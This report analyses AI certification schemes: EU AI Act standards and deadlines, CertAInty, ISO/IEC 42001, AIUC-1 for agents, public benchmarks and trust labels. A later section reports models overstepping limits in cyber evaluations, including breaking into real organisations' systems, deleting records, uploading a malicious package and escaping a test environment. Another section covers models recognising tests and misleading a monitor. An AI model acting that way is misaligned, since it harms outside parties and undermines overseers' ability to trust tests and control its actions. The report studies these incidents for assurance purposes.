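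A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme gives an AI system a presumption of conformity only with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, and only as far as the certificate covers them. The Commission must also have cited the scheme in the Official Journal. The presumption does not extend to accuracy or robustness, which the same article also covers. A face-recognition system could be well protected against attackers and still confuse one person with another. Private certificates, such as HITRUST's, do not give this presumption.

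The amendments also highlight a second way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. High-risk AI systems that fall under it and fulfil certain of its conditions are deemed to meet the Article 15 requirements. According to the European Commission's list of requested AI standards, cybersecurity will also have its own specifications under the AI Act. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives that standard's publication date as 18 November.

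If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that give the same presumption of conformity. Providers that do not follow them must justify that their own solutions are at least equivalent. But according to the July amendments, common specifications were also delayed.

### The European standards in late 2026

Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the Commission's original request, which covered ten subjects, to 22 May 2023. The standards were due by August 2025, but CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026.

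The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

An overview from the Council of the EU lists four other foundational standards, on risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. More specific standards on data sets, bias and computer vision will supplement them. The table matches these standards to the Act by subject, but the annexes of the finished standards may divide the requirements differently.

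| Article | Main European standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | AI risk management | In development, no known citation |
| 10, data | Data sets; bias | In development, no known citation |
| 11, technical documentation | None of its own | Not applicable |
| 12, logging | AI trustworthiness framework | In development, no known citation |
| 13, transparency | AI trustworthiness framework | In development, no known citation |
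| 14, human oversight | AI trustworthiness framework | In development, no known citation |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | AI trustworthiness framework; computer vision | In development, no known citation |
| 15, cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | In development, no known citation |
| 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| 43, conformity assessment | Conformity assessment framework | In development, no known citation |

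Technical documentation is not among the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, although the request as a whole covers Articles 9 to 15. This gap may matter little for most providers, because Annex IV of the Act already lists what the documentation must contain. The Act also requires the Commission to create a simplified form for smaller companies, which notified bodies must accept. But manufacturers that want to avoid outside assessment need harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement, including documentation, so the standards on the ten subjects would have to cover it between them.

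A single framework standard for most of Articles 12 to 15 could also cover some requirements better than others. Logging is fairly easy to specify, because the standard can list the events a system must record and an assessor can check the log. For human oversight, the standard would have to either set a test of how well people notice errors or accept a written description, which is much weaker evidence.

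### Why existing standards are not enough

ISO and IEC had already published several AI standards when the European work began, and adopting them would have saved time. According to an October 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Act's standards must address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas much of the international work approaches risk from the perspective of an organisation and its objectives. The standards must also set requirements for AI systems, not just for the organisations behind them, and these must be clear enough for someone to verify.

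The difference in perspective can change which risks get attention. If a bank's model wrongly rejects 50 loan applicants a year, the bank might lose little money and classify this as a minor business risk, even though the harm is serious for an applicant who loses a home as a result. ISO/IEC 42001 has four controls on assessing a system's impacts on people and society, but it lets the organisation decide how much harm is acceptable, while the Act makes protection from these risks the purpose of risk management.

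According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office considered in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act as adopted. CEN and CENELEC therefore developed EN 18286 instead of adopting the international standard for this purpose. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

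EN 18286 covers the procedures a provider needs, including those for testing, managing data and monitoring systems after release. But like other management-system standards, it does not show how well a particular system performs, so following it would not help a provider defend an inaccurate model under Article 15.

Sankaran takes a more favourable view of the international standards, matching them to the Act's rules on data, bias, transparency and risk management. The main gaps Sankaran identifies are weak enforcement, because the standards are voluntary, and too little attention to privacy in some countries. But the analysis compares the standards with the Act by subject rather than clause by clause, so it can't show that following the standards would satisfy the Act.

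The Joint Research Centre found that the experts who write the standards had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, which had also caused delays. Part of the difficulty is that one set of standards has to suit everything from exam scoring to medical imaging. More general wording makes agreement easier, but it leaves providers and assessors with more to interpret.

### Can a product standard protect fundamental rights?

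The Act uses a method the EU developed for product safety. For a lift, engineers can agree on how much weight a cable must hold and how to test it. For CV-sorting software, they would have to decide which groups to compare, which definition of fairness to use and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. These are partly political and legal decisions, and the people who write technical standards have no special authority to make them.

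Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has made this objection repeatedly. In *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the group's researcher Bram Vranken calls the delegation of AI policy to a private body "deeply problematic" and says standard-setting is being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights. According to the same article, groups representing societal interests have no vote and far fewer resources than the participating companies.

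The European Commission has mostly defended the process. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of the standards bodies. Participants must respect a code of conduct that includes this principle, and they are reminded of it at the start of each meeting. The Council of the EU's overview adds that participants come from more than 20 countries and include researchers, consumers and NGOs as well as businesses.

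This reply addresses who takes part, but not whether technical standards are suitable for settling questions about rights. The Act offers a partial answer. One of the grounds on which the Commission can adopt common specifications is that harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Representatives of elected governments then vote on those specifications.

A standard can also help to protect rights without deciding what is fair. For example, it could require providers to measure error rates separately for men and women, specify the minimum sample size and state how to report the uncertainty. Two assessors should then get similar results from the same system, and the provider could not hide a gap between the groups in an average. Someone would still have to decide whether a gap of, for example, three percentage points is acceptable, and authorities could wrongly treat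 a correctly performed measurement as settling that question.

The dispute over transparency continued into late 2026. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman investigated how the Commission ensures that the standards bodies work openly and inclusively. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request on 27 November. By then EN 18286 had been cited, but most of the other standards were still being written, so the request could still affect the ones most closely connected to fundamental rights.

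### When the requirements apply

Many descriptions of the Act still give dates that the 2026 amendments changed. The European Union postponed the obligations for high-risk systems mainly because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the current dates.

| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
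| Requirements for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, likewise says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Some parts already apply, including most of its bans on particular uses of AI.

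The new dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards are finished. If the standard on human oversight is not ready by December 2027, providers of hiring software will still have to comply with Article 14 and demonstrate their compliance without the standard. In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to set European standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications and let providers use interim results to support their claims of conformity. It is not yet law, so providers can't count on it for the 2027 deadline.

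Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model, including those sold later. If a company sells the first unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units after 2 August without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Two similar systems could therefore be on sale under different rules for years, and a buyer would need to ask which rules applied to each.

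Machinery is now regulated separately. An industrial robot with a high-risk AI component will get its AI requirements from the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission has to supplement with requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use harmonised standards for the AI Act to claim a presumption of conformity. For other products, the Commission can limit individual requirements of the Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so standards and schemes may have fewer requirements to cover for some products.

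### The articles side by side

The table compares the Act with CertAInty, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards. "Broad" means that a scheme has a whole aspect or group of controls on the subject, and "partial" means that it covers only some of the subject or covers it under other headings. The ratings compare only the subjects covered, so a scheme rated "broad" may not satisfy every clause of an article.

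CertAInty is most useful for transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which have no known harmonised standards yet. A provider could organise its evidence around CertAInty's objectives, and a certifier's test report could support the provider's case. But even meeting all 62 human oversight objectives would give no presumption of conformity with Article 14. Following EN 18286 does give a presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

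| Article | CertAInty | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards | Presumption from a harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Partial: risk assessment is one of its phases, and safety has two objectives | Partial: risk and impact assessments, with limits set by the organisation | AI risk management, in development | None known |
| 10, data | Partial: data coverage under reliability; later additions on data governance and fairness have no published counts | Partial: five controls on data, but no required level of quality | Data sets and bias, in development | None known |
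| 11, technical documentation | Partial: documents required under many objectives | Partial: a control on technical documentation | None of its own | None known |
| 12, logging | Partial: traceability of decisions | Partial: a control on event logs | AI trustworthiness framework, in development | None known |
| 13, transparency | Broad: 29 objectives, including some for affected people | Broad: four controls on information for interested parties | AI trustworthiness framework, in development | None known |
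| 14, human oversight | Broad: 62 objectives, mostly with one MOC each | Partial: three controls on the use of AI systems | AI trustworthiness framework, in development | None known |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Broad: 36 reliability objectives, some with tests | Partial: a control on verification and validation, with no minimum performance | AI trustworthiness framework and computer vision, in development | None known |
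| 15, cybersecurity | Broad, but with only five objectives | Partial: security is an optional objective | Cybersecurity, in development | None known; a cited EU cybersecurity certificate or the Cyber Resilience Act can provide another route |
| 17, quality management | Partial: MOCs that require processes | Broad, but not fully aligned with the Act | EN 18286, cited | Yes, for the requirements that EN 18286 covers |

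## Do the usual aspects cover general-purpose models and AI agents?

The usual aspects of trustworthiness still matter for general-purpose models and AI agents, but many of their requirements are written for a system with one task. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft contracts, debug software or answer medical questions, and its developer doesn't know in advance which task a customer will want. An agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, often through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Forster and colleagues, who tried out CertAInty on two image models, write that general-purpose models need new requirements and methods.

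### When there is no fixed task

CertAInty's reliability objectives start from the conditions in which a system should work. For a model that finds construction vehicles, the team could list the relevant types of bad weather. But a chatbot has to handle whatever its users type, and an agent also has to handle web pages, emails and software that other people control and can change. A tester cannot draw a representative sample from conditions that nobody can describe, so a statistical test like TÜV Austria's would work only for a narrower, well-defined use.

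One alternative is to define what the agent may do instead of what it may encounter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies agents, calls this the operating envelope. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, defines the envelope as the authorised goals, users, data, tools, actions and limits, along with the rules for approval and escalation. For example, a shop might allow its refund agent to pay back up to 100 euros per order, but only to the card the customer paid with. A tester can then check whether the agent stays within those limits, though it could still make mistakes inside them, such as refunding customers who never returned anything.

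Expected performance is also harder to state. If the shop measured only the share of complaints resolved, an agent could score 100 percent by refunding everyone. AIUC therefore recommends monitoring the sequence of actions and their consequences as well as the final output. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each action had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, an agent that took 1,000 actions would have a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

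The level of human involvement can change from one action to the next. The refund agent might read messages on its own, ask a person before making a large payment, and let a supervisor interrupt it at any time. It would then fit three of CertAInty's four levels of human involvement. Requiring approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them. AIUC suggests choosing among human approval, limits on value or frequency, and automated monitoring based on the risk.

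An agent's certificate can become outdated even if its model stays the same. A new tool, a higher payment limit or access to another database could create risks that the original assessment did not cover. AIUC recommends reassessment after such changes, preferably limited to the controls and tests they affect.

### The six domains of AIUC-1

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, launched in 2025 and applies to a particular agentic system, including its tools and permissions, not just the underlying model. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone can't show whether a company has configured and controlled its agent properly. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critical review, says the standard is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used type of audit report on how service companies protect customer data.

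The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 active requirements in six domains. Under each requirement, it lists measures that a company "should" take and others that it "may" take. The table gives the number of each, and the number of requirements that call for testing by outside experts. All counts are calculated from AIUC's text.

| Domain | Requirements | Identified as optional | Outside testing | "Should" measures | "May" measures |
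|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| Security | 10 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 17 |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | 3 | 29 | 12 |
| Reliability | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Accountability | 15 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 18 |
| Society | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 5 | 6 | 118 | 66 |

The third column contains only the requirements that AIUC calls optional in its response, so at most nine safety requirements and 13 accountability requirements are mandatory. The security domain probably has further optional requirements. When the standard had 49 requirements, the compliance vendor Aguardic described security as a mix of mandatory and optional requirements, and the data and reliability domains as entirely mandatory. Some requirements also apply only to agents with certain capabilities. For instance, the requirement on secure patterns in generated code does not apply to a booking assistant that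 never writes code.

AIUC-1's 51 requirements have an evenness index of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for CertAInty's objectives. But human oversight, CertAInty's largest aspect, has no domain of its own in AIUC-1, and most of the standard's provisions on it are optional. The three optional safety requirements cover flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring the system across risk categories, and letting users intervene in real time. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* also lists the first as optional. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "may" measure.

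In its response, AIUC maps AIUC-1 to the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices, including one on human oversight. Every item AIUC lists for that practice is either an optional requirement or a "may" measure. But AIUC also recommends there that staff at financial institutions be able to pause an agent, and that someone test whether the intervention works. An agent could apparently earn an AIUC-1 certificate without meeting that recommendation.

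To limit harm, the standard also calls for restrictions on which tools an agent can use, checks on the details of each tool call, and caps on transactions. For a refund agent, a firm cap of 100 euros may well be more dependable than a tired employee approving each payment. But the cap would be much less help to a customer whose legitimate claim the agent keeps rejecting and who needs to reach a person.

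Fairness also gets little coverage. Bias is listed with angry responses and offensive content as a harmful output that a company should prevent and outside experts should test for. Measures to detect and reduce bias are in the "may" category. Some transparency requirements appear mandatory, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI, but documenting how major systems work is optional.

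### What AIUC-1 tests

The six requirements for outside testing cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the customer defines, hallucinations and tool calls. Each requires tests at least every quarter. An adversarial attack on an agent can be instructions hidden in material it reads. Tool-call tests check whether an agent takes unauthorised actions, accesses restricted information or makes decisions outside its intended scope.

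Cursor, whose coding agent is certified under AIUC-1, describes tests of how the agent handled potentially destructive actions, including running unsafe commands and deleting data. The standard also requires Cursor to undergo a full audit every year. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security vendor Mindgard, puts the number of adversarial scenarios at more than 5,000. The requirements call for records of the results and fixes but set no maximum failure rate, so a reader of the certificate would need the test report to know how often the agent failed.

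The society domain has no outside testing. Its two requirements concern the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the evidence for both is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is a reasonable way to spare small companies from repeating specialised and sensitive tests. However, it means the certificate relies on first-party evidence for the most severe harms in the standard, and the developer's results may not apply once a company has fine-tuned the model or given it new tools.

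### What changed in 2026

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In the first update of 2026, it merged a requirement on documenting approvals into one on accountability, and a requirement on transparency reports into one on system transparency. The wiki page *AIUC-1* reports that this update changed 26 requirements and added categories of evidence. According to Mindgard, the January revision also added controls for voice agents.

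The July release has one more requirement in each of the data and security domains than the version Aguardic described. The new requirements appear to be the highest-numbered ones, which cover keeping passwords and other secrets from leaking and avoiding known weaknesses in generated code. *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), which Lovable wrote with AIUC, explains that coding agents need their own rules because they produce software and database structures that can directly affect a company's live systems, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read.

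These changes probably explain why sources give different totals. The standard would have had 51 requirements before the mergers, 49 after them, and 51 again once AIUC added the two on coding. Two sources that both give 51 can therefore be referring to different sets of requirements.

Frequent updates suit a technology that changes this quickly, and few standards bodies could match the pace. But the updates also make certificates harder to compare. An agent certified in February and one certified in August have passed different versions of the requirements, so a buyer would need to check whether the first has since been tested against the newer version.

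### Who decides what AIUC-1 covers

AIUC develops the standard, carries out the recurring technical evaluations, reviews the assessment and issues the certificate. External auditors, who must be accredited under AIUC-1, check the operational controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and controls. ISO/IEC allows a scheme owner to act as the certification body too, so this arrangement is not improper in itself. But AIUC earns more if more companies are certified, and no outsider appears to decide whether its requirements are strict enough.

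*What to Make of AIUC-1* describes AIUC as venture-backed and argues that how much weight its certificates carry will depend partly on the standard's governance. Corporate buyers are also likely to influence the standard. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author joined the standard's consortium, credits the standard to a group that includes Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks. Companies like these buy or sell a lot of enterprise software, so they would want protection against leaked data, rogue actions and financial losses.

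The standard's wording partly supports this criticism. One requirement protects the company's trade secrets, another separates customers' data, and a third prepares for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. Nothing comparable protects a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects, since the applicant isn't the agent's customer. Much of AIUC-1 is, in effect, a review of business risk. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC and the American accountants' body behind SOC 2 use that description for a certification on which they have partnered.

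Resilient Cyber defends AIUC-1 as operational and testable. It argues that standards have not kept up with agents and that organisations without a standard improvise, usually badly. This is a good argument for using AIUC-1, but not for its choice of subjects. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and publishes its changes. It also says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could spread the same false confidence across many companies.

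Comparing AIUC-1 with an outside list is a better check than weighing either side's motives. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The table matches these principles by name to the contents of AIUC-1. In the table, "core" means a "should" measure under a requirement that AIUC doesn't identify as optional.

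| Principle | Closest content in AIUC-1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits on data access, actions and tool calls | Core |
| Traceable identity | A unique identity for each agent | "May" measure |
| Auditability | Logs of the system's activity | Core |
| Validated deployment | Testing and approval before deployment | Core |
| Adversarial resilience | Quarterly adversarial testing by outsiders | Core |
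| Multi-agent stability | Secure connections between agents, but not the behaviour of groups of agents | Partial |
| Runtime assurance | Alerts when an agent exceeds its security limits; broader monitoring | Core; optional |
| Interruptibility | A way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional |
| Legibility | Notice that an AI is acting; documentation of the system | Core; optional |
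| Human oversight | Human review of risky outputs; approval of sensitive actions | Optional; "may" measure |

AIUC-1 is strongest on the subjects a security department usually handles. Its weaker matches mostly concern people's ability to understand and stop an agent, and interactions between several agents. Corporate influence is one possible explanation. Another is that testable requirements on these subjects are hard to write, a difficulty that also left CertAInty with few tests for human oversight.

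### What public benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models. If benchmarks covered every aspect of trustworthiness, a certifier of general-purpose models could run the relevant ones. Two studies examined how far this was possible under the EU AI Act.

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues translated the Act's broad requirements into technical ones for language models, then looked for benchmarks to measure each. They ran the resulting suite on 12 models, which did poorly in areas such as robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found shortcomings in the benchmarks. The models are long outdated, but the method is still useful because it separates weaknesses in a model, which appear as low scores, from requirements that nobody can yet score meaningfully because there is no good benchmark.

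LatticeFlow, a company that took part in COMPL-AI, now includes the January 2026 version of AIUC-1 in its catalogue of frameworks. It lists 49 controls from the standard but has not yet assigned evaluations to them. Many of the controls, such as a policy on data retention, would not suit a benchmark.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting from the benchmarks. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks and had a language model decide which of the capabilities and tendencies in the EU's rules for general-purpose models each question concerned. They compared the model's classifications with those of people to validate the method. The first version of the study reported these results:

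| Subject | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 28.9% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication, autonomous AI development | 0% |

The first two subjects are tendencies of a model, and the next two are systemic risks, which could affect society on a large scale. The last row lists capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. A certifier relying on these benchmarks would have plenty of evidence about whether a model invents facts but almost none about whether it could escape supervision.

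Counting questions exaggerates this imbalance, because a hallucination test can consist of thousands of short questions, whereas a single test of an agent may take hours and count once. Public benchmarks are also only part of the evidence, since developers and government institutes run tests of dangerous capabilities that they don't fully publish. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage that appeared in their history. The study therefore shows how little a certifier could check with off-the-shelf public tests in 2025, but it doesn't measure how much testing was being done overall.

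### Frontier safety frameworks and general risk standards

Developers of the most capable models have written their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These focus on a few severe risks, including help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The developer tests whether a model is capable enough to make such harms more likely and applies stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability.

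General risk standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework, start with the organisation and how its system is used. The organisation identifies the relevant risks, judges how likely and serious they are, decides what is acceptable, and keeps the result under review. This process can cover discrimination, privacy and everyday errors, which rarely come near the thresholds in a frontier framework. But the standards do not list the dangerous capabilities to test for, so a company that has not thought of a particular risk could follow the standards carefully and still miss it.

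The two approaches complement each other. For a bank's chatbot, the model developer's framework might cover the risk of the model helping someone build weapons, while the bank's own risk management covers unfair or incorrect advice. AIUC-1 similarly combines the two when it accepts the model developer's results on catastrophic misuse. Neither approach guarantees a test of whether a model that can harm outsiders would do so without being asked, if that helped it finish its task.

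### Models that attacked real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the models' behaviour in detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

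All the tests involved exercises in which a model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the instructions stated that the model had no access to the internet. Because of a misconfiguration, it did. The instructions also failed to specify which systems were part of the exercise. Four models were involved, in seven runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work:

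- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had a similar name to the fictional target. It deleted some of the company's records.
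- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model continued its attack in most cases.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic closely studied three incidents and attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the exercise.

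None of the usual aspects fully covers these incidents. CertAInty's cybersecurity aspect aims to protect an AI system from attackers, but here the AI system was the attacker. Reliability doesn't capture the problem either, because the models were persistent and often effective at what they were trying to do. Safety is the closest match in CertAInty, but it has only two objectives. AIUC-1 covers the incidents better, with requirements on unauthorised actions and tool calls. However, its tests depend on someone having specified what is authorised, and the instructions for these exercises didn't do this.

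The right heading would not have been enough either. Anthropic already assessed its models for recklessness and related problems, and had described milder examples in earlier reports, but its checks before release did not reveal behaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real situations.

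The incidents also show why a requirement to keep logs is weaker than a requirement to examine them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs with unauthorised access. A certifier who drew 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. The fourth incident dated from January, but the first search did not cover it, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

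A model's stated reasoning can also mislead an assessor. Anthropic first concluded from the transcripts that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and later said this claim was too strong. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This supports AIUC's recommendation to rely on records of actions and their results, and to treat a model's explanations as unverified. But records alone would not have shown whether the model was confused or reckless, so Anthropic also altered the evidence in the transcripts, reran the model and examined its internal activity.

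The configuration also matters. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and Anthropic reports that one set of those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. A certificate for the product could therefore be justified even if the underlying model had behaved badly in tests, but not if a customer could use the model without the safeguards.

### Models that suspect a test

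Certification by testing assumes that a system behaves in much the same way when nobody is assessing it. This is a safe assumption for an image classifier, which cannot detect an assessment, but language models can recognise that someone is evaluating them. UK AISI calls this evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own work, because it may lead models to change their behaviour and make the results less reliable.

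A model can notice that a test looks artificial and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. But when a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, a certifier cannot easily tell whether it would also behave well in ordinary use.

If a model responds to a feature that never appears in the tests, as in Shakhovska and colleagues' proof, more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. One such feature could be a sign that the situation is real. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 treated a real system as a simulated one and acted recklessly. In both situations, a test's result can depend on whether the model takes its surroundings to be real. Neither CertAInty's published aspects nor AIUC-1's requirements call for an assessor to examine this.

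Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. It warns that without this access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. A certifier of agents would usually have to get this access from the model's developer, because a company that applies for a certificate but only uses the model through an online service cannot provide it.

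## What do people infer from a certificate with uneven coverage?

A certifier can look up which aspects of trustworthiness a scheme leaves out, but a customer may see only a name, a logo and a few headings. Several experiments have found that such labels increase people's trust in AI, but no known experiment has tested whether people assume that a certificate covers aspects it leaves out.

### Why buyers need certificates

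The maker of an AI system knows much more about it than its buyers do. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies management research on certification to this information gap. Some properties, which the paper calls credence attributes, become visible only after many observations. For example, one rejected job applicant can't tell whether a hiring system discriminates, but a certifier with data on thousands of decisions can. Others, called Potemkin attributes, are invisible from outside, however long someone watches. For instance, an assessor needs inside information to find out whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before selling it.

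A certificate narrows the gap only if it is accurate. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification fails. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate misdescribes the system, usually because the applicant adopted the requirements on paper but not in practice. In means-ends decoupling, the applicant meets the requirements, but meeting them does not achieve the scheme's purpose.

Uneven coverage fits means-ends decoupling better. A hiring system's certificate for "trustworthy AI" can be accurate and still mislead an employer who assumes it covers fairness. A scheme without fairness requirements could even make the system less fair if the developer moved staff from fairness testing to security because only security counted towards the certificate. Cihon and colleagues call this displacement the waterbed effect.

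To keep certificates accurate, they recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Some evidence suggests that good certification works. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that these practices were associated with better environmental performance. But more accurate assessments would not help with aspects of trustworthiness that no one assesses.

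### A label on six uses of AI

The most detailed study of how the public reads such a label is *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023). It draws on interviews with 12 people without AI expertise and a survey of 302 others, representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. The study used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria in four categories. The foundation behind the label, the Swiss Digital Initiative, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the study. The last column of the table gives the number of interviewees whose expectations matched the official definition.

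| Category | Criteria | Example | Matched expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | Encrypt data in transit | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | 8 | Take responsibility for managing data properly | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | 9 | Keep the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | Treat users equally, with no price discrimination based on their data | 2 of 12 |

A reader can see the right heading on a label and still misunderstand what the assessor checked. For example, a reader might take "reliability" to mean that a chatbot gives correct answers, when the assessor checked only that it stays online.

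In the survey, each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in both, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had received it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also increased. The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so part of the increase may reflect participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

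The label eased worries about how companies store data and whether they share it, but not worries about performance. One interviewee wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been right 99 percent of the time rather than 80 percent, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

Only 55 percent of the 302 survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, while 21 percent disagreed and 24 percent could not say. Yet 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label. At least 47 participants must therefore have been more willing to accept a decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. That may be reasonable, since partial reassurance is still worth something, but it suggests that noticing a gap in a label's coverage doesn't stop people from giving the system more credit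 overall.

### Newer experiments

A label is more persuasive when it lists the aspects of trustworthiness. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a simple label for trustworthy AI increased trust and the intention to use a system, and that a label listing the principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. The first experiment's 128 participants were recruited through social media and direct messages and had an average age of 28, so they were not typical of the public. In an earlier thesis on the same subject, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Glaum (2024) also asked participants which requirement mattered most, and they chose transparency.

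The labels in these experiments did not list any aspects that the assessor had left out. A scheme owner could therefore gain trust by listing only the aspects its scheme covers. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. This could be unfair to a good system whose maker never applied for a label. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a label which is either present or absent cannot distinguish such a system from one that failed.

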